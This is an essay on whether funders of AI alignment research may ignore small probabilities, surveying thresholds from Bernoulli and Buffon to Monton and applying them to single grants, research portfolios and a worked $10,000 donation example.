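# Ignoring small probabilities in alignment funding: single grants and whole research portfolios

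## What it means to ignore a small probability

Probability discounting means treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero when making a decision, however much is at stake. Some philosophers defend it as a rule of rational choice. Regulators do something similar when they classify a risk as *de minimis*, meaning too small to need action. Critics object that a small chance of saving a great many people still has value, and that many small chances can combine into one that is no longer small.

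The dispute matters to people who fund work to prevent catastrophes, including AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some funders support alignment research because they think a powerful system with the wrong goals could cause human extinction or something about as bad. Even if they are right, any single grant is very unlikely to be the one that prevents such a catastrophe, though all the grants together may have a much better chance. Someone who ignores small probabilities could therefore reject every grant on its own and still approve of the whole programme.

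### Expected value

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to maximize expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Petra Kosonen's introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two charities. Charity A will certainly save one person. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves no one. A's expected value is 1 life and B's is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so a donor who follows the rule picks B, even though it will probably save no one.

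One defence of the rule appeals to the long run. A donor who backs a thousand charities like B, with independent chances of success, can expect about ten to succeed and save about 10,000 people in total, while a thousand charities like A would save only 1,000. But this defence gets weaker as the chance of success shrinks. Kosonen's essay also describes a charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. Its expected value is also 10 lives, yet someone who backed a thousand such charities every second for the age of the universe would still almost certainly save nobody. In the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) concludes that the long-run argument cannot show that people should always maximize expected value, because in some circumstances a different policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better.

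### From the St. Petersburg game to fanaticism

Mathematicians noticed the trouble three centuries ago. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent a set of problems about games of chance to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort; the letters survive in Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated in 2013. Gabriel Cramer of Geneva later simplified one of the problems into what people now call the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth, and so on. The expected prize is

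½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which has no limit. Someone who maximizes expected winnings should pay any finite price to play, and yet Cramer and Bernoulli agreed that no sensible person would pay even 20.

Pascal's mugging produces the same trouble as the St. Petersburg game, but with finite numbers instead of infinitely many possible prizes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The contents of the wallet are worth about one happy day to Pascal. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy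 days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, against a loss of about one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger asks for the probability before he names the prize, so whatever figure above zero Pascal gives, the mugger can name a prize large enough to justify handing over the wallet. A natural defence is to assign lower probabilities to bigger promises. If the probability falls faster than the prize grows, the mugger cannot raise the expected value by promising more. Yudkowsky worried that some well-known formal methods of assigning probabilities do not have this property. They assign a hypothesis a probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, with longer programs getting lower probabilities. Since a very short program can specify an unimaginably large number, the promised value can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

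Philosophers call the general view behind such choices fanaticism. On this view, for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability above zero, there is some payoff large enough that having that probability of getting it is better than the guaranteed outcome. Most people find this hard to accept, though there is a strong argument for it. Kosonen discusses a story by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about a person with one year left to live. The devil offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Next he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², then a thousand with 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the remaining chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent, so each seems worth taking. After some 50,000 trades, the person has a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly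 die immediately.

Getting from the separate bargains to the final verdict relies on transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who thinks the person should have kept the single year has to either give up transitivity or, like someone with a discounting threshold, refuse one of the trades, even though that trade makes the reward enormously larger and hardly changes the chance of getting it.

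### Counting small chances as nothing

Bernoulli proposed such a refusal in a letter to Montmort in February 1714, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they add a great deal to the expectation. Cramer instead thought that beyond a certain fortune more money brings no more pleasure. He showed that if every prize above about 16.8 million counts as equal to 16.8 million, the game is worth only 13. A similar modern view is that value itself has an upper limit. Kosonen points out that, when applied to lives, this view has an ugly consequence. It implies that saving some very large number of people for certain can be better than saving any number, however large, with a probability just short of one.

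Bernoulli replied in 1728 that Cramer had missed why people refuse to play. A player who pays 20 comes out ahead only if the first five tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32, so the player regards losing as practically certain. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never say at what point a probability becomes zero. Bernoulli had already conceded that nobody could fix the point exactly. Later writers have proposed thresholds ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion.

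Probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting, is the modern form of Bernoulli's proposal. In the simplest version, one ignores every outcome with a probability below a threshold *t*, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and then maximizes expected value as usual. Other versions ignore the extreme outcomes, or whole states of the world. With a suitable threshold, Pascal keeps his wallet, the St. Petersburg sum stops after a limited number of tosses, and charity Z is worth nothing.

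The simplest version can treat two options as equally good even when one *statewise dominates* the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A free lottery ticket with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a life statewise dominates having no ticket, but someone who deletes the tiny chance must call the two equally good. Letting ignored possibilities break ties fixes this example, but Kosonen shows that the same problem recurs in more complicated ones.

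Stochastic dominance is a related test that compares only the probabilities of outcomes, regardless of which states of the world produce them. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it has a higher chance. Suppose that, depending on a fair coin flip, one programme saves one person on heads and three on tails, while a second saves two on heads and one on tails. The first does worse on heads, so it does not statewise dominate the second. It does stochastically dominate the second, because both are certain to save at least one person and have a 50% chance of saving at least two, but only the first can save three.

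### A probability of what?

Arguments about AI risk often conflate the probability that a catastrophe happens with the probability that a particular effort prevents it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction is in the next decade, give answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and never anything like one in a sextillion. The essay points out that people reason about probabilities like 10% all the time. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* similarly argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are unlikely to apply to attempts to reduce a baseline risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

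This is a good answer to a critic who thinks the catastrophe itself is far-fetched, but it is less useful to a donor deciding about one grant. The *difference-making probability* of a grant is the chance that a catastrophe happens without the grant and does not happen with it. This cannot exceed the probability of catastrophe without the grant, so a high baseline allows a sizeable effect but does not guarantee one. If the catastrophe is 10% likely whether or not the grant goes ahead, the difference-making probability is zero.

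Grant applications tend to discuss a different probability, the chance that the project succeeds technically. Suppose a team wants money to develop a test for hidden goals in AI models, and the test has a 30% chance of working (all the figures here are invented). For the grant to prevent a catastrophe, several other things must also be true. The team must be unable to find the money elsewhere and no other group can produce the same test in time, which together have a 20% chance. The developer of the dangerous system must use the test and act on the result (5%). The world must otherwise be heading for a catastrophe (10%), and it must be one that only this test would catch (1%). If each figure is estimated with the others taken into account, their product is 3 in a million. A reviewer could then correctly give three probabilities for the same application: a 10% chance that the catastrophe happens,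 a 30% chance that the project works, and a 0.0003% chance that the grant prevents the catastrophe. A rule that ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would exclude only the last of these.

Relative and absolute risk reductions are similarly easy to confuse. A 1% relative reduction in a 10% risk brings it down to 9.9%, which is an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The gap widens when the baseline is low. Kosonen considers a $10,000 donation to pandemic prevention, starting from a probability of about 1 in 22,000 that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next hundred years. The donation lowers that risk by 1 in 2.5 billion in relative terms and about 1 in 50 trillion in absolute terms. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a trillion would donate based on the relative figure and refuse based on the absolute one. The absolute figure is the relevant one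 because it measures how much the chance of extinction changes.

Even the absolute reduction in risk equals the difference-making probability only if the grant cannot backfire. Some alignment research might also help developers build dangerous systems sooner. The net reduction in risk is then the chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one, which could be close to zero even if both chances are fairly large.

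### Added up over what?

Once a donor has settled on the difference-making probability, they still have to choose what to apply the threshold to. A single grant is the smallest natural unit. A research agenda is a line of research whose projects share assumptions about how to achieve alignment, and it may contain dozens of grants from several sources. A funder's portfolio is everything that one donor or foundation funds, often across several agendas. The field includes all funders and researchers. Larger units usually have a larger chance of making a difference, so a large enough unit may exceed a threshold that none of its parts could.

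How quickly the chances grow depends on whether the events are independent. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. Bernoulli gave an example in a 1732 letter to his cousin Daniel. Someone who lends 1,000 coins to a dealer with a 10% chance of bankruptcy has a 10% chance of losing everything. Splitting the money between two such dealers reduces that chance to 1% if their bankruptcies are independent, although the expected value is 900 coins either way. It also raises the chance of at least one bankruptcy from 10% to 19%. If both dealers had staked their business on the same ship, the chance that both fail and the chance that at least one fails would each be 10%, the same as with one dealer.

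For grants, the relevant small probability is the chance of success. Each independent long shot a funder adds raises the chance that at least one will succeed, but long shots that all depend on the same assumption can fail together, however many there are.

Adding up small probabilities across people can also reverse a verdict about harm. Kosonen imagines someone at a celebration who fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit by the falling bullet. If we judge the shot person by person and ignore small probabilities, it is good for everybody, even though it will very probably injure somebody.

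Bernoulli faced this choice when he worked out what the St. Petersburg game is worth to a man who refuses to pay 20 for it. In one calculation he added together the chances of all the prizes above 20, which come to 1 in 32, and treated any probability up to that level as null. This also excluded the prize of 16, and the game came to 2. In another he excluded the prizes above 20 one at a time. Each has a probability below 1 in 32, so he kept the prize of 16, and when he repeated this calculation in 1732 he got 2½. The two answers differ by only half a coin, but the same choice decides whether a threshold removes one alignment grant, a whole agenda or nothing at all. A donor who wants to ignore small probabilities therefore has to say what the probability is of and what it is added up over.

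## Thresholds that have been proposed, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion

The largest proposed threshold for ignoring a probability is about 200 billion times the smallest. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from counting the probability over different things, such as a day, a lifetime or a single gamble.

### Buffon, Condorcet and everyday risks

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon published the best-known early threshold in 1777 (English version in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca's *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, 2010). He wanted a probability that people already treat as zero. Because he thought people fear death more than anything else, he used the chance that a healthy person will die within the next day. According to his mortality tables, the odds were 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours.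 Buffon reasoned that a man of that age, though experienced and mature, does not worry about dying today. He concluded that any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero.

Buffon applied the rule to hopes as well as fears. By this rule, a man with one ticket in a lottery of one prize and ten thousand blanks has no reason to hope. Buffon suggested that if the man insists on buying a ticket every day, one should bet him at even odds that he will die before he wins.

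The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, wrote to Buffon in 1762 that he approved of the method but that it seemed to lead to a smaller number. The tables include men who are already ill and do fear death, so the men who feel no fear must face a lower risk than the average. Bernoulli suggested 1 in 100,000. Buffon granted that a healthy man's odds might be slightly better than the tables implied, but saw little need to go as far as 1 in 100,000.

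The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, accepted that people ignore the chance of dying today, but attributed this to thoughtlessness. He imagined a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death, and asked whether a reader whose name was on one of the ten thousand tickets would feel perfectly easy. Most people would not, although the risk is about the same as the daily risk they ignore. The fact that people ignore the daily risk is therefore poor evidence that they are right to do so.

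Buffon himself answered a similar objection, that someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend will write a note about it the same day in case he dies. Buffon replied that the man does this out of honesty, to give his friend peace of mind, and that people often do more for others than for themselves. This reply makes his threshold less useful to donors, because he concedes that people take precautions against a 1 in 10,000 chance when somebody else would bear the loss.

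The French mathematician Condorcet proposed a threshold of 1 in 144,768 in 1785. *In Defence of Moderation* (Jacob Barrett, 2024) describes both French thresholds as based on everyday probabilities that people routinely neglect. An old actuarial treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, dismisses both fractions as arbitrary, but says each man might usefully work out what risk his own temperament lets him disregard.

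Buffon's threshold also depends heavily on his choice of a day as the period. A man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year (1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵) and about a 1 in 14 million chance of dying in the next minute. The danger is the same throughout, but it counts as zero over a minute or a day and not over a year. Similarly, a man who buys a ticket every day in a lottery with 1 in 10,000 odds has an even chance of winning within about 19 years.

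### One in a million

The regulators' term *de minimis* comes from an old legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*. The philosopher Martin Smith notes that the maxim means the law does not concern itself with trifles.

The most familiar threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of getting cancer over a lifetime. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted it in the 1970s for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in food, after first proposing 1 in 100 million. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act use the same figure. If existing rules leave the person most exposed to a type of factory with a cancer risk above one in a million, the Environmental Protection Agency has to consider stricter rules. Courts have sometimes refused to read an exemption for tiny risks into a law that does not mention one. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), an appeals court ruled that a ban on cancer-causing colour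 additives applied even to a dye with an estimated lifetime risk of 1 in 19 billion.

Buffon's threshold applies to the risk over a day, while the regulators' threshold of one in a million applies to the risk over a lifetime. Spread evenly over 70 years, a lifetime risk of one in a million is about 1 in 26 billion per day. For a steady daily risk, the regulators' threshold is therefore more than two million times stricter than Buffon's, although the two figures differ only by a factor of 100.

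The regulators' figure also covers only one person and one substance. If 300 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, about 300 of them will get cancer from it. If drinking water contains 500 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and the risks add, then each person's total risk is 1 in 2,000. US regulators have mostly assessed chemicals one at a time, so they could approve all 500 without anyone deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. A regulator could instead set a single limit for all the chemicals combined, but would then have to know what they all are and how they interact.

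Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that this problem has no good solution. Someone who applies the threshold to each risk separately can ignore a certain death. Suppose a leak is sure to kill one of ten million people, and nobody knows which. Each person's risk is only 1 in ten million, so a person-by-person rule ignores all ten million risks. Someone who applies the threshold to the total avoids this, but has to identify and add up far more risks than a person with ordinary information and reasoning ability can. They conclude that a *de minimis* threshold has no place in a theory of how people should decide.

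The risk analysts Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* The two sides are partly answering different questions. An agency with a small staff may do well to skip tiny risks and check the total occasionally, even if its rule would fail as a general theory of rational choice. A foundation is in a somewhat better position because it has a list of its own grants, though it knows much less about what everyone else is funding.

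### Monton's fifty dollars

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a far lower threshold in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximize expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and close to death. In *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay for Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies how to give effectively, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck explains how Monton arrives at his number.

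Monton derives his threshold from what he would pay to play a version of the St. Petersburg game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8). Monton would pay $50, which amounts to counting the first fifty prizes and ignoring the rest, so his threshold lies between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹. The second figure, the chance of 51 tails in a row, is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

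The same calculation works for any threshold *t*. Someone who ignores prizes with a probability below *t* values the game at about log₂(1/*t*) dollars, rounded down. The table gives this value for each proposed threshold, including one in a trillion, which a recent essay, *In Defense of Timidity*, uses as an example of a threshold with vague edges.

| Proposal | Threshold | Where the number comes from | Counted over | Price of the game |
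|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon (1777) | 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 does not fear dying today | One day | $13 |
| Daniel Bernoulli (1762) | 1 in 100,000 | The same, for men in good health | One day | $16 |
| Condorcet (1785) | 1 in 144,768 | A mundane risk that people neglect | One such risk | $17 |
| US regulators (1970s on) | 1 in a million | A round number for a risk close to none | One person's lifetime, one substance | $19 |
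| *In Defense of Timidity* | 1 in a trillion, within a range from 1 in a billion to 1 in a quadrillion | An example | One option in a choice | $39 |
| Monton (2019) | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Paying $50 for the St. Petersburg game | One play of the game | $50 |

The last column shows that the game is a poor guide to where to put the threshold. Each extra dollar that someone is willing to pay halves their threshold, so the thresholds implied by paying $40 and $50 differ by a factor of about a thousand. Few people know to within $10 what they would pay to play an imaginary game. A factor of a thousand can easily determine whether a grant's chance of success is ignored. The invented grant in the previous section had a 3 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore that chance, but it is above a one-in-a-million threshold and exceeds Monton's threshold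 by a factor of billions.

Monton argues for having a threshold on the grounds that people live only once, so they have good reason to avoid a choice that will probably make their life go badly, even if it maximizes expected utility. This is persuasive for someone betting their savings on a coin flip, but less clearly relevant to a foundation, which can lose the money for one grant without coming close to ruin.

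### Probabilities too small to estimate

Clatterbuck's essay gives a different reason for ignoring small probabilities, which is that people usually cannot estimate them. People can calculate the chance of 50 tails in a row because they understand how fair coins behave, but they have no comparable model of muggers who promise magical rewards. A figure of 1 in a billion for such a promise mostly reflects ignorance about the world, and Clatterbuck argues that a person may sometimes treat such a figure as zero.

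She compares evidence to a ruler. Someone who measures a board with a ruler marked only in centimetres can tell that it is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but cannot reliably tell 10.4 from 10.6. Similarly, weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. If someone cannot distinguish 1 in a billion from zero on their evidence, they may use zero when deciding, just as they may use one half in place of 0.50001.

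Monton gives a similar argument about a mugger who wants a wallet containing one dollar and promises a billion dollars tomorrow in return. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that the mugger will pay. The victim should also consider that, if he refuses, a second mugger might offer two billion. If that is more likely than 1 in 2 billion, he does better to wait. Since nobody can estimate such chances accurately enough to compare them, Monton recommends ignoring them all. He adds that people should prefer life-changing decisions that they would not question if the probabilities changed by a tiny amount.

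On this account the threshold varies with the quality of the evidence, which makes it less arbitrary than a fixed number. Clatterbuck concedes that some arbitrariness remains, since someone must still decide how unclear the evidence has to be before rounding a probability down. The account also doesn't support Monton's figure, which comes from a game whose chances are known exactly.

Clatterbuck tests it on an asteroid heading for Earth. Someone can buy a missile whose chance of deflecting the asteroid is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rounding that chance down to zero looks reckless, because an underestimate could lead to the destruction of the world, while an overestimate would only waste a missile. She accepts this, and suggests that the buyer should then act on a higher figure from the range. Rounding down becomes more reasonable when several tiny chances favour different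 choices. For example, terrorists might steal the missile and use it to knock the asteroid towards Earth. She applies this to AI, where a donor who counts the chance that a new technology will avert a catastrophe should also count the chance that it will hasten one.

For most alignment grants, the defence applies only if the evidence cannot distinguish the chance of success from zero. Being unsure how small the chance is does not by itself meet that condition. The invented grant's 3 in a million chance came from multiplying five separate estimates. If each of the five could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 80 million to 1 in 1,400, a range that does not include zero. A funder who thinks the research agenda might be completely misguided, or that the grant is as likely to do harm as good, has a stronger case for rounding down.

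In a note, Clatterbuck acknowledges that her defence may fail when zero lies outside the range of reasonable estimates. She also worries that rounding down could be too easy to justify. A cautious person will nearly always give some credence to a theory on which the chance is exactly zero, and if that were enough, they could round down whenever they liked.

Rethink Priorities also uses rounding down in its Portfolio Builder, a tool that helps donors divide a budget between projects. Clatterbuck says the tool uses tail discounting, so it ignores the very best and very worst outcomes up to a certain total probability. She does not specify whether it does this for each project separately or for the portfolio as a whole, which could make a large difference. Suppose a donor ignores anything below 1 in 1,000 and backs 100 independent projects, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge success. If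 the donor assesses each project separately, they ignore all of those chances, but the portfolio has about a 1% chance of at least one huge success.

### The devil's deals

All of these proposals have the same problem, whatever threshold they use. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, derive it from the previous section's story of a dying person who trades with the devil, where deal *n* gives 10ⁿ years of happy life with probability 0.999ⁿ.

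| Deal | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | Just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | Just under 1 in a million |
| About 35,200 | About 10³⁵²⁰⁰ | About 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

A trader with Buffon's threshold accepts the first 9,205 trades and refuses the next one, although it is no worse than the ones before. He would still refuse if the devil multiplied the years by a billion, or any other number, instead of ten. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if, however strictly one defines a slight decrease in probability, there is some payoff and some slight decrease in its probability that no larger payoff can make up for.

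Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be timid, *reckless* (essentially their word for fanatical) or non-transitive. If a theory is not timid, there is always a better deal at a slightly lower probability. Transitivity then makes the last deal in a series of such deals better than the first.

Smaller steps do not help someone with a threshold. Even if the devil lowered the probability by a billionth at a time, one step would still cross the threshold. He also cannot approach it forever without passing it, because once he is close enough, one slight decrease takes him to the threshold and another takes him below it.

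A foundation that ignores chances below one in a million has to prefer a grant with a 1.001 in a million chance of saving a city to one with a 0.999 in a million chance of saving the whole world. It has to do so even if its staff could easily have been wrong about the third decimal place in either estimate.

Beckstead and Thomas find timidity and recklessness both implausible, and they do not favour giving up transitivity either. They point out that some long shots are worth taking even on timid theories. In the devil's deals, for example, the trader with Buffon's threshold has a 99.99% chance of dying that night after 9,205 trades. One with Monton's threshold makes about 35,000 trades and is left with almost no chance of survival. If the last deal seems wrong because the person will almost certainly die, none of the proposed thresholds fixes the problem. A threshold of one half would stop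 the trading at deal 693, but nobody could follow a rule of ignoring a 49% risk of death.

### Personal, gradual and vague thresholds

Clatterbuck reports that Monton regards the threshold as subjective, so each person may have a different one, provided they use the same one in every context. This is a reasonable answer to someone who asks why the threshold should be 1 in 2 quadrillion and not 1 in 3 quadrillion. But the devil can still find the trade that each person refuses and ask why they refuse that one. A subjective threshold also means that two employees of the same foundation could agree on every fact about a grant and disagree about whether its chance of success is large enough to count, with neither making a mistake.

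One could also phase in the discount gradually, giving smaller probabilities less and less weight instead of ignoring all those below a threshold. But if value has no upper limit, the theory is still either reckless or timid. If every probability above zero gets some weight, a large enough payoff can always make up for a low probability, so the theory is reckless. If the weight reaches zero at some probability above zero, a slight decrease in probability at that point makes any payoff, however large, count for nothing, so the theory is timid.

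Barrett answers that the threshold is vague. He accepts that a large enough gain can always make up for a slight loss of probability, so long as both probabilities are big enough to matter. The devil's argument must then also assume that a slight decrease can never turn a probability that matters into one that does not. Barrett compares this to the ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet if you keep removing grains, you eventually have no heap. Philosophers disagree about where such arguments go wrong, but they do not conclude that a single grain is a heap.

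If the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague in the same way, then each of the devil's trades should look fine on its own and the last deal should still look terrible, which is how most people react. Barrett can also point to clear cases of negligible probabilities. In one of his examples, a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or fund research on a mythical substance that has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. That chance is below every threshold in the first table.

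This is a good reply to the complaint that no exact cut-off could be right, but larger payoffs still stop mattering somewhere in the series, even if there is no fact about exactly where. Barrett thinks this drawback is worth accepting to avoid fanaticism. His reply helps a funder less than a philosopher, because a philosopher needs only some clear cases to show that fanaticism is false, while a foundation also has to decide about the unclear ones.

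*In Defense of Timidity* treats "tiny probability" as a term that depends on context, like "tall". A six-foot man is tall in most places but short for a professional basketball player. In the essay's example, the normal threshold is 1 in a trillion, but chances above 1 in a billion always count and chances below 1 in a quadrillion never do. Between those limits, the threshold can move when an option just below it has a much higher expected value than one above it, or when two options with similar payoffs fall on either side of it by a tiny margin. The essay also discounts options with negligible payoffs, so that a near-certainty of almost nothing cannot beat a small chance of something important.

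The devil can exploit the first of these rules. Later deals in the series have enormously higher expected values, so the threshold keeps falling to allow them until it reaches 1 in a quadrillion. Deal 34,522 is the first with a probability below that limit, and under the essay's rule the trader must refuse it, whatever the payoff. The rule therefore still has a sharp cutoff, now at the bottom of the range instead of the middle. Making the bottom limit vague as well would remove the cutoff but leave some cases undecided again.

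The essay draws one conclusion that depends on who is acting. It assumes that one person's donation to a project meant to benefit the far future has a chance of success below any reasonable threshold, and infers that individuals may spend their money on something else. Rich societies can contribute enough to raise the chance above the threshold, so any duty to prioritize such projects falls on them.

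## One donation of $10,000 to AI safety

*In Defense of Timidity* assumed that one person's donation has too small a chance of success to count. Kosonen's thesis provides a way to check this by estimating what a particular donation would achieve. The donor is Shivani, a character adapted from work by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. She can spend $10,000 on bednets that protect people from malaria or on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, pandemics or asteroids.

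### From 0.1% to 1 in 10 billion

Kosonen assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the next hundred years, and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce this risk by a relative 1%. The absolute reduction is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Shivani's $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion. If her donation accounts for a proportional share of the reduction, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

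The calculations for the other two risks are similar. Astronomers are confident they have found every asteroid wider than 10 km in at least 99% of the sky, which leaves about a 1 in 150 million chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century. Such an impact has perhaps a 1% chance of killing everyone, so the risk of extinction from an asteroid is 1 in 15 billion. Completing the search would cost at most $1.2 billion, and Kosonen assumes it would cut the remaining risk by 5%.

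| Risk | Chance of extinction (or as bad) in 100 years | Cost of the full programme | Relative cut in the risk | Absolute reduction from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | $250 billion | 1% | About 1 in 50 trillion |
| Asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | $1.2 billion | 5% | About 1 in 33,000 trillion |

On these figures, a dollar spent on AI safety reduces risk about 5,000 times as much as a dollar spent on pandemic prevention. This is partly because the risk from AI is 22 times as high, but mostly because $1 billion is supposed to achieve for AI what takes $250 billion for pandemics.

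If Shivani buys bednets, she saves about 2.5 lives, at a little over $4,000 each. The AI donation matches that in expected value if 25 billion future lives are at stake, since 25 billion × 10⁻¹⁰ = 2.5. A population of 11 billion people who each live 80 years would produce that many lives in 182 years. Kosonen also considers a future of 87,000 years on Earth, a low estimate based on natural extinction risks, with no space settlement or digital minds. About 12 trillion people would live in that future, so the AI donation would save 1,200 lives in expectation. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count, it would save 0.8 lives in expectation, fewer than the bednets would.

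Kosonen deliberately chose low figures for AI. In a survey published in 2018, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1 in 10. With the same 1% cut, Shivani's donation would lower the risk by 1 in 200 million if the risk is 5%, and by 1 in 100 million on Ord's estimate. The $1 billion figure is Greaves and MacAskill's judgement. All the inputs date from 2021–22 or earlier, so a present-day estimate could be quite different.

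### The money needed to reach each threshold

At Kosonen's rate, one dollar lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁴. Dividing a threshold by that number gives the donation that would just reach it.

| Threshold | Proposal | Donation that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | 5 cents |
| 1 in a trillion | *In Defense of Timidity* (as an example) | $100 |
| 1 in a million | US regulators | $100 million |
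| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | $690 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Daniel Bernoulli | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | $10 billion |

The probability that Shivani's donation makes a difference is 200,000 times Monton's threshold, a hundred times the example threshold in *In Defense of Timidity*, and a millionth of Buffon's threshold. The essay's conclusion about individual donors applies to Shivani only if its adjustable threshold is set close to the upper limit of 1 in a billion.

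The table assumes constant returns, meaning that every dollar reduces the risk by the same amount. This is doubtful for very small and very large sums. Nobody can do research with five cents, although five cents might have a minute chance of letting an organization afford one more researcher. At the other extreme, constant returns would imply that $100 billion eliminates the risk. If each billion instead removed 1% of the remaining risk, reaching Buffon's threshold would cost about $10.5 billion, only slightly more than under constant returns. It would cost much more if the good projects ran out first.

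A more pessimistic view of AI risk does little to help Shivani's donation meet the higher thresholds. Her $10,000 would lower the risk by one in a million only if $1 billion lowered it by ten percentage points, which is all of the risk Ord estimates. Even if a catastrophe were certain and $1 billion were certain to prevent it, her proportional share would be 1 in 100,000, which is still below Buffon's threshold.

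No amount of money spent on preventing asteroid impacts can reach a threshold of one in a million, because eliminating the entire risk would lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in 15 billion. Monton's threshold is low enough to reach, but Shivani would need to give about $170,000.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

These comparisons apply each threshold to the difference Shivani makes. Naive discounting instead applies the threshold to the probability of each outcome, which gives a different answer. If Shivani does nothing, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1%. If she donates, it is 0.09999999%. Both are above every threshold in the table, so she ignores no outcomes. She compares her options by their ordinary expected values and gives the money to AI safety. Her 1 in 10 billion effect is never compared with the threshold, because it is the difference between two much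 larger probabilities.

This result depends on treating "an AI catastrophe this century" as one outcome. Kosonen points out that one could just as well describe an extinction by its date and hour, for example between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. If the 0.1% is spread evenly over the century, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 for any given year, about 1 in 37 million for a day and about 1 in 880 million for an hour. Someone with a threshold of one in a million would count the catastrophe if they divided it by year but ignore it if they divided it by day. Monton's threshold is much lower, but the chance for any given millisecond would still fall below it.

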